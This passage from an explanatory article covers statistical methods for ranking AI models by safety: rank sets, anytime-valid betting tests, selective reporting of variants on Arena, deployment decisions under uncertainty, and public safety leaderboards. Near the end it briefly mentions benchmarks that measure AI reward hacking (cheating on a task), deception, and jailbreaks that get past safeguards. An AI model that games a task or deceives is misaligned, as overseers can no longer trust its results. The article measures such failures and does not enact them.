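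The lab can also express the limit in terms of the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge never labels a safe answer unsafe and catches 90% of D's unsafe answers. It would then have to miss more than 60% of A's unsafe answers before A's true rate reached D's. People could check for an error that large by regrading a random sample of each model's answers.

If the lab is unsure which of a few procedures to use, such as which of several judges, it can compute each model's rank set with every procedure and report all the ranks that appear in any of them. If at least one procedure is right, the combined sets have at least the coverage of that procedure's sets, with no further correction. However, a pair of models then counts as resolved only if every procedure resolves it in the same direction.

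This is a demanding standard. DeepSeek V3 came last with all 12 of Zhang's judge instructions, but its margin over the next-worst model ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 points. At the smallest margin, 13.3% against 8.3%, the two models are about 2.3 standard errors apart if the lab ignores pairing. Correcting for all 15 pairs of models requires 2.94 standard errors, so even DeepSeek V3's last place would remain uncertain unless a request-by-request comparison resolved it.

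## What if models are tested repeatedly, or only some results are shown?

The rank sets described so far assume that the lab fixes the list of candidates and the number of prompts in advance and looks at the results once. In practice, engineers often check scores during a test, stop when the order seems clear, and add prompts when two models are close. They also add new checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and may publish results for only one of them. Any of these habits can raise the error rate well above the stated 5%.

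### Looking at the results repeatedly

Every look at a running test is another chance to find a difference that doesn't exist. If two models are equally safe and the critical value is 1.96, a single look gives a false difference in 5% of evaluations. Ten equally spaced looks give at least one false difference in about 19% of evaluations, and with enough looks one is practically certain. Optional stopping means ending a test because of its results.

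Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured how repeated testing affects whole rankings. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and computed simultaneous rank sets with a nominal error rate of 5%. With one planned look at the results, at least one set was wrong in 3% to 4% of runs. With 200 looks, this rose to 30% for an exact paired test and 51% for a test based on the normal approximation. Exact ties are the worst case. When the closest models differed by 0.4 percentage points, 200 looks produced a false statement in 5% of runs with the exact test and 12% with the normal approximation.

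A lab that needs only a few looks at the results can schedule them in advance and raise the critical value. For one pair of models and five equally spaced looks, Pocock's method from clinical trials raises it from 1.96 to about 2.41. If the lab wants to look at any time, it needs an anytime-valid method, whose error guarantee holds however often the lab looks and whenever it stops.

### Betting on every pair

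Khosravi and Huo's method imagines gamblers who bet on the order of two models. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, on every prompt, stakes a quarter of it on "A is safer than C". If both models behave safely or both fail, the money stays the same. If only C fails, it grows by a quarter, and if only A fails, it shrinks by a quarter. After three prompts on which only C failed and one on which only A failed, the gambler has 1.25³ × 0.75, or about 1.46 units. In general, the wealth after prompt *t* is

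*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ*Z*ₜ),

where λ is the share staked and *Z*ₜ is 1 if only C fails, −1 if only A fails and 0 otherwise.

If A is not safer than C, the bet is fair or unfavorable, so the gambler can't expect to gain, whatever the stopping rule. A wealth process with this property is called an e-process. Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make it large:

P(*E*ₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

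To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as they reach 20 units. If they reached 20 in more than one in 20 repetitions, their average final wealth would exceed the 1 unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. A wealth of 20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level, even if the lab checked after every prompt.

The best stake depends on the unknown difference between the models, so the method averages over five gamblers with different stakes. In the earlier pairing example, C failed on 22 prompts that A passed, and A failed on 5 that C passed.

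| Share staked on each prompt | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6 |
| 6% | 2.6 |
| 12% | 6.4 |
| 25% | 32 |
| 50% | 234 |
| Average | 55 |

The average of 55 is above 20, so the lab could conclude that A is safer than C if it had planned only this comparison.

To rank all the models, the method computes such a wealth for every ordered pair and then tests every possible ordering, as Al Mohamad and colleagues' partitioning method does. For each ordering, it averages the wealths of the statements "X is safer than Y" that the ordering contradicts, and permanently discards the ordering when the average reaches 20. An average of e-processes is itself an e-process, so the method has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding the true ordering.

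The ordering C, A, B, D, E, from safest to least safe, contradicts ten statements. One of them, "A is safer than C", has a wealth of 55. Given the lab's counts, the wealth of "B is safer than C" is at most about 21, however the two models' failures overlap. The other eight statements go against the observed order and have wealths below 1. The average wealth of the ten statements is therefore below 9, so the ordering stays in the confidence set.

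The method then reports only what all the surviving orderings agree on. If some place A ahead of C and others don't, the order of A and C remains unresolved. As long as the true ordering survives, everything reported about all the models is correct each time the results are checked.

Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, including ties. For longer lists, a simpler rule resolves a pair when the pair's own wealth reaches *M*(*M* − 1)/α, where *M* is the number of models. For five models and α = 0.05, this threshold is 400. No ordering contradicts more than 20 statements, so if one of those statements has a wealth of 400, their average wealth is at least 20.

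### What repeated looks cost

The freedom to check results at any time makes small differences harder to establish. With the same 22 and 5 prompts, the paired test for a single look separates A from C even after correction for all ten pairs, but the betting method does not. If the observed rates stayed the same, the lab would need about 1,400 prompts to reach a wealth of 400, compared with about 740 for a planned single look.

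The disadvantage was smaller in Khosravi and Huo's experiments, which compared their betting method with the stepdown method of Mogstad and colleagues on the 20 highest-scoring of 395 language models, using six benchmarks. After a quarter of the questions, the methods designed for one look had resolved up to eight percentage points more of the true differences than the betting method. Halfway through, the betting method matched or exceeded the stepdown method on five benchmarks and was four percentage points behind on the sixth.

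However, the betting method had an advantage there because it treated each benchmark as a finite list of questions. A lead becomes harder to reverse as fewer questions remain, and the method adjusts its bets for this. The advantage applies only to claims about the benchmark itself, not about other prompts.

The guarantee also requires the list of models to be complete before testing starts, and the prompts to come in random order or as independent draws from a population. The lab can't choose the next prompt based on earlier results, and every model still in the test must answer every prompt. The lab may drop a model at any time but can't bring it back.

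Labs may also rerun the same benchmark, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. In nine of the runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, always because of three closely matched models. A lab that reran the test until its favorite passed a close rival might not need many runs. Gao and colleagues' version of the betting method lets analysts check the results after every complete run if they fixed the stakes and the grouping of questions beforehand. It resolved the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs, but its conclusions apply only to the questions tested.

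### Testing where the order is unclear

Looking at results early can save money, since a lab can stop testing models whose position is already clear. Khosravi and Huo needed only 6.2% of the answers in a full evaluation to determine which of the 395 models were in the top three on MMLU. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, they needed 31%, because a larger share of them were close to third place.

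Best-arm identification, named after the arms of slot machines, is the problem of finding the best of several options in as few trials as possible. A typical algorithm, LUCB, keeps testing the current leader and its most plausible challenger until their confidence intervals no longer overlap. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, note that such algorithms usually test each model separately and so lose the precision gained by comparing models on the same prompt.

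Their own method, PACE, combines the two ideas. To find the safest of five models, it tests five hypotheses, one for each model. It tests "C is the safest" by betting that particular rivals, chosen from past results, will do better than C on the next prompt, and it drops C if the wealth from these bets reaches 20. PACE needs no correction for the number of candidates, because its answer can be wrong only if it drops the truly safest model. A wealth of 55 against C would therefore be enough here, though it is too little for the full ranking. PACE also gives most new prompts only to models whose status is still in doubt, and occasionally gives a prompt to all five.

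With 15 models, PACE needed 35% to 38% fewer answers to find the top five than Khosravi and Huo's method did when it also dropped models early, partly because PACE doesn't order the models within the top five. PACE may never finish if two models are exactly tied at the cutoff, so a lab should set a maximum number of prompts and report all the remaining candidates if it reaches that number.

A lab can also choose prompts adaptively. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict which prompts will lead people to clearly prefer one answer. The method ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. To keep the test valid, it multiplies the wealth at each step by the prompt's share of the target population divided by the probability of selecting that prompt. Without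 this factor, the result would describe the selected prompts instead of the target population.

### When past votes determine the next comparison

Arena's operators choose which two models each voter sees, and they show new and leading models more often, which can bias the ranking. Arena's scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one score and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two scores. Real preferences don't fit this pattern exactly, because one model may be better at code and another at poetry. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, influenced most by the pairs compared most often. Two platforms with the same users could produce different rankings if they paired models differently, even with unlimited votes.

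The remedy is to divide each vote's weight by the probability that the platform would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of being chosen then counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested this with ten models and 10,000 simulated votes per run. Nine times out of ten, the platform compared two of the five models leading at the time. Without weights, a nominal 90% interval for the difference between two scores contained the true difference as little as 40% of the time for some pairs. Weighting raised the lowest coverage to 88%.

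Even with valid methods, there are often too few human votes to rank models precisely. Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29. They therefore add an AI judge's predictions, which are cheap but may be biased. Suppose the judge prefers A to B on 60% of a large set of prompts without human votes. On a smaller set with votes, the judge prefers A on 62% and people prefer A on 55%. The judge overstates the preference for A by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 60% minus 7 points, or 53%. The method also estimates how much weight to give the judge's predictions, and ignores them if they are useless.

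In these experiments, votes on randomly chosen pairs identified the best model with the required confidence in 38% of runs. Concentrating the votes on pairs that could still affect first place raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. The prompts and answers were real, but another AI model simulated the voters, so the gain with real people could differ. The guarantee is approximate and holds only at a time fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover choosing when to stop based on the results. The platform must also keep giving every pair a minimum chance of selection, and Sargent and colleagues prove that a judge can't remove this requirement when human preferences are noisy.

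### Variants that readers never see

Suppose a lab tests 20 checkpoints and publishes only the result with the lowest unsafe rate. The family of comparisons includes all 20 checkpoints, even though readers see only one. If all 20 are exactly as safe as a competitor's model, and all the scores are independent and equally precise, the published checkpoint will lead the competitor by more than 1.96 standard errors in about 21% of evaluations, compared with 2.5% for a single checkpoint. A critical value of 3.02 would bring this back to 2.5%, but readers can't apply it unless they know about the other 19 checkpoints. The correction would be unnecessary if the lab had picked the checkpoint using other data and run the published test only once.

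In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this kind of selection was possible on Chatbot Arena, because some developers could test many variants under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they released. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's image leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena.

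Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice to measure the effect of chance. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated how much a developer gains by choosing the best of many variants, but the paper gives inconsistent results: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

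Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. It also said that any developer could test several variants, and that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than expected from chance, because their confidence intervals overlapped.

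That last point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, since a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from this chance variation. The copies' intervals extended about 21 points to either side, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. At that precision, the best of 27 identical variants would be expected to gain about 22 points by chance. Arena's smaller figure is plausible for 3,000 votes, because more votes make each score more precise. The size of the problem therefore depends mainly on how many votes each variant receives.

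Arena's technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates this kind of luck from real differences between variants, and argues that benchmarks should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the public gets the same model that received the score. With Llama 4 Maverick, the public at first got a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the version on its leaderboard was customized for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer.

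Arena has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which Arena updated in April, requires a developer that shows an unreleased model on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. A model that a developer tested anonymously before release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and weights votes to correct for unequal sampling. But developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to about three variants at a time.

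New votes correct for the winner's curse, as new prompts do, if they replace the old ones. If Arena added 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, about 60% of the original bias would remain. New votes also can't show whether a developer chose a variant that pleases Arena's voters but performs worse elsewhere. Private testing is common enough for this to matter. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

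### Preregistration and full logs

A lab preregisters a test by recording its plan beforehand, preferably with an outside organization. The plan should name the candidates, the population of prompts, the judge, the error level, the main claim and either the number of prompts or an anytime-valid method. If the lab names model B in advance, for example, it can use B's marginal set instead of the wider simultaneous one. Outsiders can also check that the lab didn't choose the comparison after seeing the results.

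Development continues after the plan is written, so the lab also needs a rule for new checkpoints. One option is to divide the 5% error probability in advance, allowing 2.5% for the first comparison, 1.25% for the second, and halving the allowance each time after that. The total never exceeds 5%, however many checkpoints follow. But later comparisons require stronger evidence, with a critical value of about 3.2 for the fifth. A lab that expects many checkpoints may do better to screen them on separate prompts and run the formal test only on a few finalists.

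A full log lists every run of every candidate, including abandoned runs, with the model version, the time and the individual answers in order. Readers can use it to count the candidates and correct for all of them. If the prompts came in random order, they can also correct for optional stopping by applying the betting method to the logged answers, using standard stakes not tuned to these data. This analysis stays valid even if the lab stopped when the results suited it best.

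Neither remedy works if the lab leaves out runs, so the test's operator is better placed than the lab to keep the log. Arena, for example, could publish the number of private variants behind each score without revealing anything else about them.

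## Should a lab deploy the top-scoring model when its rank is uncertain?

The company in the five-model example has narrowed its choice to A, with 20 unsafe answers in 1,000, and B, with 26. A's lead is only 0.90 standard errors. Some statisticians and economists would deploy A anyway, because the company has to deploy something and A is more likely to be the safer model. Others argue that acting on such small leads produces false claims and pointless changes of model.

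### The argument for the better score

Manski (2026) argues in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* against using significance tests to choose medical treatments. The usual test allows a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment but a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, and nothing in statistical theory justifies treating the two mistakes so differently. The test also does not account for how much harm each mistake does. Manski would instead judge a decision rule by its regret, which is the probability of choosing the worse option multiplied by the resulting loss.

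*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) shows by example how much the choice of error probabilities can matter. Patients live one year on average with the standard treatment, and either four months or five years with a new one. With a 5% chance of wrongly choosing the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing the standard one, the regret is 1/30 of a year if the standard treatment is better and 4/5 of a year if the new one is. Swapping the two probabilities would cut the larger regret to 1/5 of a year.

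For A and B, let *d* be the true difference between their unsafe rates and *s* the standard error of the observed difference, 0.67 percentage points. A company that always takes the model with the lower observed rate chooses wrongly with probability Φ(−*d*/*s*), so its regret is

*d* × Φ(−*d*/*s*).

Regret is low when the true difference *d* is small, because a mistake does little harm, and when *d* is large, because mistakes are rare. It peaks when *d* is about 0.5 points. At that difference, the company picks the worse model in 23% of evaluations and loses 0.11 points on average, or about 1,100 extra unsafe answers per million.

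The table compares this rule with two that keep B unless A's lead is significant.

| Lead that A needs to replace B | Highest regret if A is safer (unsafe answers per million) | Highest regret if B is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1.645 standard errors (one-sided 5% test) | 5,600 | 55 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 6,900 | 25 |

The minimax-regret rule is the one with the smallest maximum regret. Stoye proved in 2009 that, for yes-or-no results and equal sample sizes, this rule is to choose the option with the better score and toss a coin if they tie. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews this result and Tetenov's extension, which gives different weights to losses from a wrong switch and from a missed improvement. By Tetenov's criterion, the 5% test is best only for someone who regards the loss from a wrong switch as about 102 times as serious as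 an equal loss from a missed improvement.

*Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) describes an older and in some ways stronger result by Bahadur. If scores are normally distributed and equally precise, picking the candidate with the best score is at least as good as any other rule that treats the candidates alike, whatever their true scores. A company that tests whether A and B differ, and splits its users between them if the difference isn't significant, can therefore expect a worse result than if it had simply used A, the higher scorer.

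A Bayesian calculation also favors A, which is safer with a probability of about 0.81 under the flat prior. Writing *z* for A's lead in standard errors, the expected loss from choosing A is

*s* × [φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))],

or about 0.07 unsafe answers per 100, because B might be safer after all. The expected loss from choosing B is 0.67 per 100. With the narrower prior for versions of one model, the expected losses are 0.07 and 0.25. The advantage is smaller, but A remains the better choice under any prior that treats the two models alike, as long as they answered equally many prompts.

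### Unequal numbers of prompts

These results depend on equal precision. Stoye's exact rule subtracts one half from each model's share of safe answers, multiplies the difference by the model's number of prompts, and chooses the model with the larger product. A's product is 1,000 × 0.48 = 480. If D had answered 1,100 prompts with 53 unsafe answers, its product would be 497, and the rule would choose D, although its unsafe rate is more than twice A's. The rule guards against a worst case in which one model's safe rate is as far above 50% as the other's is below it. That case is irrelevant when every candidate answers safely more than 90% of the time.

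This problem also occurs in real data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) reports 18 subgroups in which the minimax-regret rule withheld an intervention that a one-sided test at the 5% or 10% level would have provided. In many of these subgroups, the groups being compared were unequal in size. The rule could also provide an intervention whose estimated effect was negative.

Picking the model with the best score isn't safe when sample sizes differ, either. Suppose a sixth model, F, gives one unsafe answer to 100 prompts. Its observed rate of 1% is the lowest, but very imprecise. If the lab expects true rates to average 3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, combining that expectation with the data gives estimates of about 2.8% for F and 2.5% for A. Gu and Koenker recommend estimating the distribution of true rates from all the candidates' scores, which works better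 with dozens of candidates than with five. A lab can avoid most of this problem by testing every candidate on the same number of prompts.

Even the best possible rule may often choose wrongly. Gu and Koenker consider selecting the top tenth of a large group when measurement error is as large as the true variation. Even with a rule that uses complete knowledge of both distributions, only about half the members selected belong in the top tenth.

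### The argument for controlling errors

Avelar Menendez and colleagues warn that acting on unsupported differences between language models can lead to unnecessary switching and poor allocation of tasks. Suppose a lab compares its deployed model with a new version every month, and the two are always equally safe. If the lab always deploys the model with the better score, it will switch about six times a year with no gain in safety. If it switches only when the new version leads by at least 1.96 standard errors, it will switch about once every three years.

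None of these switches makes the product less safe, so the strength of the objection depends only on how much time and money switching takes. The lab can estimate this and compare it with the expected improvement, whereas a significance threshold leaves out that comparison.

The case for error control is much stronger for public claims than for deployment decisions. Deploying A requires only that A be the better choice given the evidence, but announcing that A is safer than B asserts a fact that other people may rely on. The company can deploy A and truthfully say that the evaluation did not establish which model is safer.

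A strict threshold also makes sense when the people who submit the evidence profit from a favorable decision. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) reviews Tetenov's 2016 analysis of a regulator facing a developer who knows more about the product. The regulator can make a harmful product's chance of passing so low that testing it is no longer profitable. If a trial costs $1 million and approval is worth $20 million, a 5% chance of passing removes the expected profit. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) likewise choose the p-value threshold based partly on how it affects whether a profit-seeking applicant takes part. A similar problem can arise inside a lab if a team proposes its own model and can keep submitting new versions, but not when a lab with no favorite compares a fixed list of models.

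*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) offers a way to combine the two approaches, in which an analyst recommends an action together with an upper limit on its loss that holds with, say, 95% probability. Here, the intervals from multiple comparisons with the best already let the analyst recommend deploying A with such a limit, namely that its true unsafe rate is at most 0.9 points above that of the safest candidate.

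A company with an acceptable default can use the upper limit to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Suppose the default is an older model with a known unsafe rate of 3%, and no candidate's rate can exceed 10%. If the company adopts the recommended model only when its upper limit is 3% or less, the company's expected unsafe rate is at most 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 10%, or 3.35%. A's joint upper limit is 3.1%, so the company would keep the older model.

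The model with the best score doesn't always have the best guarantee. Andrews and Chen found such cases when choosing language models to answer queries. If A had given 4 unsafe answers to only 200 prompts, its observed rate would still be 2.0%, but its upper limit, corrected for two candidates, would be 3.9%, compared with 3.6% for B. A company that mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome could reasonably prefer B.

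When a company chooses privately between acceptable models that were tested equally well, the argument for deploying the one with the better score seems stronger to me. The company has to use one of them, and ignoring model A's higher score doesn't make model B any safer.

### When B has other advantages

Suppose B costs $2,000 less per million answers. With the flat prior, the company expects about 6,000 more unsafe answers per million from B, so B is the better choice only if preventing an unsafe answer is worth less than about 33 cents. With the narrower prior, the expected difference is about 1,700 answers, and the threshold rises to about $1.20. The company can weigh greater capability the same way if it can decide how many additional unsafe answers the extra useful work would justify.

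If B is already deployed, the company should compare the cost of switching with the same expected benefit. Tetenov's weights are another way to express caution, and under them A's lead of 0.90 standard errors justifies a switch unless a wrong switch counts more than about 11 times as heavily as a missed improvement. If users have reported few serious problems with B over a year of use, the company should include that in its estimate of B's safety instead of only raising the threshold for A.

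Differences in severity can reverse the choice. Suppose 3 of A's 20 unsafe answers gave practical help with serious crimes, while all 26 of B's were minor. If a serious failure counts as much as ten minor ones, A's total is 47 and B's is 26. B has the lower total whenever a serious failure counts more than three times as much as a minor one. But A's weighted total depends largely on three answers, and the difference of 21 is only about 1.1 standard errors. Adding prompts designed to provoke serious failures would help more than enlarging the whole test.

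### An unresolved difference is not equivalence

It would be a mistake to conclude that A and B are equally safe and choose the cheaper one. Manski describes the same mistake in an early trial of a COVID-19 treatment. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The 95% interval for the difference in mortality ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher. The trial's published conclusion was that "no benefit was observed", although the data were compatible with a large benefit.

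To show that B is safe enough to replace A, the company can again use an indifference margin. B is non-inferior to A if its true unsafe rate is higher by no more than this margin. The company can claim non-inferiority at the 5% level if the one-sided 95% upper limit for the difference lies below the margin:

0.6 + 1.645 × 0.67 ≈ 1.7 points.

The evaluation doesn't show that B is non-inferior to A with a margin of 1 point, nor does it show that A is safer than B. If the observed rates stayed the same, the limit would fall below 1 point at about 7,600 prompts per model. If the models were in fact equally safe, about 2,800 prompts per model would give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

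The company should set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose 1.8 points just because the results meet that margin. The right margin depends on how much harm unsafe answers do. For a product that gives 10 million answers a month, a margin of 1 point allows up to 100,000 additional unsafe answers a month. If B saves $2,000 per million answers and preventing an unsafe answer is worth $1, the margin should be 2,000 answers per million, or 0.2 points.

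Neuhof and Benjamini use a margin of 2 percentage points in an example with the MMLU knowledge test. That may be reasonable for accuracy, but it would be as large as A's observed unsafe rate. They recommend choosing the margin based on knowledge of the application. A lab that wants to base it on the spread of the scores should set aside part of the data, or part of the permitted error probability, to do so.

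A lab can also build the margin into its rank sets by requiring evidence that a difference exceeds it. With a margin of 1 point and a critical value of 2.81, E still comes last, but D's lead over E exceeds the margin by 2.83 standard errors, only just enough to pass. A's lead over D no longer passes, so each of the first four models could hold any rank from 1 to 4. Because these sets reflect only differences large enough to matter to the lab, two models can share a range even when one is certainly a little safer.

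### How many prompts would settle the order?

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. To detect a difference *d* with 80% power, the lab needs about

*n* = (*c* + 0.84)² × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)] / *d*²

prompts per model, where *c* is the critical value and 0.84 is the 80% quantile of the standard normal distribution. If the true rates are 2.0% and 2.6%, a planned comparison of A and B with *c* = 1.96 needs about 9,800 prompts per model. With a correction for all ten pairs, it needs about 16,600. At 9,800 prompts, the corrected test would succeed only about half the time. Pairing would lower both numbers if the models failed on many of the same prompts.

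Many published rankings lack this much power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the size of two public benchmarks with the number of questions needed to detect the observed differences. One set of results covered five models on four tasks, and 11 of the 40 pairwise comparisons fell short of 80% power. These 11 included all seven comparisons with a gap of 2 points or less and none with a gap above 5 points. After correcting for 40 comparisons, 14 fell short.

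MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, had less than 80% power to distinguish the models in 4 of the 9 neighboring pairs in the top ten. This rose to 6 of 9 when Kotawala allowed for differences between the 14 subjects. These benchmarks test capability, so the results don't show how common the problem is in safety rankings.

The measure is also easy to misinterpret. It treats the observed difference as the true one, so for a single pair it contains the same information as the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. A pair passes if its difference is at least 2.80 standard errors. The lab's comparison of A and B has about a tenth of the prompts it would need to pass. That figure can help the lab plan another test, but it isn't evidence that the models are equal.

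A lab that only needs to make a good choice can often use a smaller sample. Manski describes a melanoma trial that enrolled 1,939 patients to achieve its desired statistical power. The planners considered a 5-point difference in survival important and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 5, or 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret below that level, even counting a side effect of surgery.

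The same reasoning applies to A and B. A test with 80% power to detect a 1-point difference needs about 3,500 prompts per model. A lab that accepts a 20% chance of missing that difference accepts an expected regret of 0.2 points. If the lab deploys the higher-scoring model, about 330 prompts per model are enough to keep expected regret below 0.2 points. The smaller test would seldom support a public claim and would reveal little about rare, severe failures.

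The company may also be able to postpone its choice. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) defines the A-value as the highest cost at which another test is worthwhile under minimax regret. If the second test is as precise as the first, the A-value for models A and B is about 2.4% of the standard error of their difference, or 0.016 points. A company expecting 10 million answers should therefore run another 1,000 prompts per model if that costs less than it would pay to prevent about 1,600 unsafe answers. This assumes that waiting does no harm.

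Their formula implies that the usual threshold for deciding, a lead of 1.96 standard errors, is optimal only if an equally precise second test costs about 0.15% of the standard error. In this example, that cost equals the harm from about 10 unsafe answers per million. If testing is more expensive, the company should require a smaller lead before deciding.

### Several safety measures at once

A company may care about several kinds of failure. The table adds two invented measures for A, B and C, with ranks among the three models in brackets. The ranks do not yet account for chance error.

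| Model | Harmful answers | Deception | Data leaks | Worst rank | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% (1) | 4.0% (3) | 1.0% (1) | 3 | 2.3% |
| B | 2.6% (2) | 3.5% (2) | 2.0% (2) | 2 | 2.7% |
| C | 3.7% (3) | 2.4% (1) | 4.0% (3) | 3 | 3.4% |

The selection method determines which model is chosen, because A has the lowest average, B has the best worst-case rank, and only C meets limits of 4% for harmful answers, 3% for deception and 5% for data leaks.

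Worst-case rank is the least satisfactory of these methods. It ignores the size of the differences, and removing an unrelated candidate can change it. Without C, both A and B would have a worst rank of 2, so B would lose its advantage over A even though neither model had changed.

Minimum standards are suitable for failures that good results elsewhere can't make up for. To claim that one model meets every standard, the lab can test each at the 5% level without correcting for the number of standards. A model that actually falls short of one has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The drawback is lower power, since a model with an independent 80% chance of passing each of three tests passes all three only 51% of the time. The lab still needs a correction if it tests several models and deploys one that passes.

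A weighted score lets a lab trade one kind of failure against another. Manski recommends this approach for medicine, where a drug may prevent strokes but cause serious bleeding, and the choice depends on how bad each outcome is for the patient. In the table, A is better than B unless a deceptive answer counts more than 3.2 times as much as a failure of either other kind. People who give deception different weights can still agree on A if all those weights are below 3.2. Once it has chosen weights, the lab can compute a standard error for the weighted difference and apply the same methods as for a single measure.

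I would use minimum standards for the most serious failures and a weighted score for the rest. If people can't agree on the weights, the lab can still exclude a model that is worse than another on every measure, but it may have to leave the remaining models unranked.

### A procedure for the lab

The following procedure uses one safety measure, which can be a weighted score. The example assumes an absolute limit of 5%, an indifference margin of 1 point and an error level of 5%.

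1. Before testing, write down the candidates, the prompt population, the safety measure, the limit, the margin, the error level and the criteria for choosing among close candidates. Here the lab decides to take the cheapest model shown to be within 1 point of the safest, or the model with the lowest observed rate if none qualifies.

2. Give every candidate the same prompts, and drop the models that are clearly above the absolute limit. E's observed rate of 9.0% is far above 5%, so the lab drops it. D's 4.8% is too close to the limit to settle the matter, so D stays in for now.

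3. Compute the best-model set, still correcting for all five original candidates. It contains A and B.

4. Choose within the set by the criteria from the first step. The upper limits on how much less safe each model could be than the safest other candidate are 0.9 points for A and 2.1 for B. Only A is within the margin, so the lab chooses A even if B is cheaper.

5. Test A on new prompts and deploy it only if the result shows a true unsafe rate below 5%. About 350 prompts would give a model with a true rate of 2% roughly a 90% chance of passing. If A fails, the lab may test B only if its plan allowed for a second attempt. Testing each at the 2.5% level would keep the total chance of approving a model above the limit to at most 5%, but would require somewhat more prompts.

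## What should a regulator require behind a claim that a model is the safest?

A regulator or a public buyer has reason to ask for stronger evidence when a developer advertises "the safest model" than a company would need to pick a model for its own product. The company bears much of the harm if it picks the wrong model, but a mistaken safety claim can harm everyone who believes it.

Several public rankings can already be used to support such claims. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index for 56 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks models separately on 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking (cheating on a task instead of doing it properly). *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the nonprofit FAR.AI, counted the jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards) that worked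 on leading models. Stanford University's HELM Safety combines five older benchmarks, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system a grade.

| Ranking | What it compares | Size | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Index | Refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones | 56 models, five evaluations | One composite score |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Unsafe behavior, one hazard at a time | 20 models and 25 scenarios for reward hacking | Percentages, with intervals for reward hacking |
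| AI Security Leaderboard | Resistance to jailbreaks | Four current models; 1,000 random and 500 expert-made attacks | Counts with 95% intervals, and two tiers |
| HELM Safety | Safe and accurate answers on five benchmarks | 24 models at launch, later 81; 100 to 58,492 items per benchmark | Scores and their average |
| AILuminate | Answers that break a content standard | About 12,000 unpublished prompts | Five grades, from poor to excellent |

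### Small samples behind precise scores

Gray Swan's front page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% for reward hacking and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never in the other 24. A difference of 7.5 percentage points on a single scenario would be enough to produce the gap between the two models.

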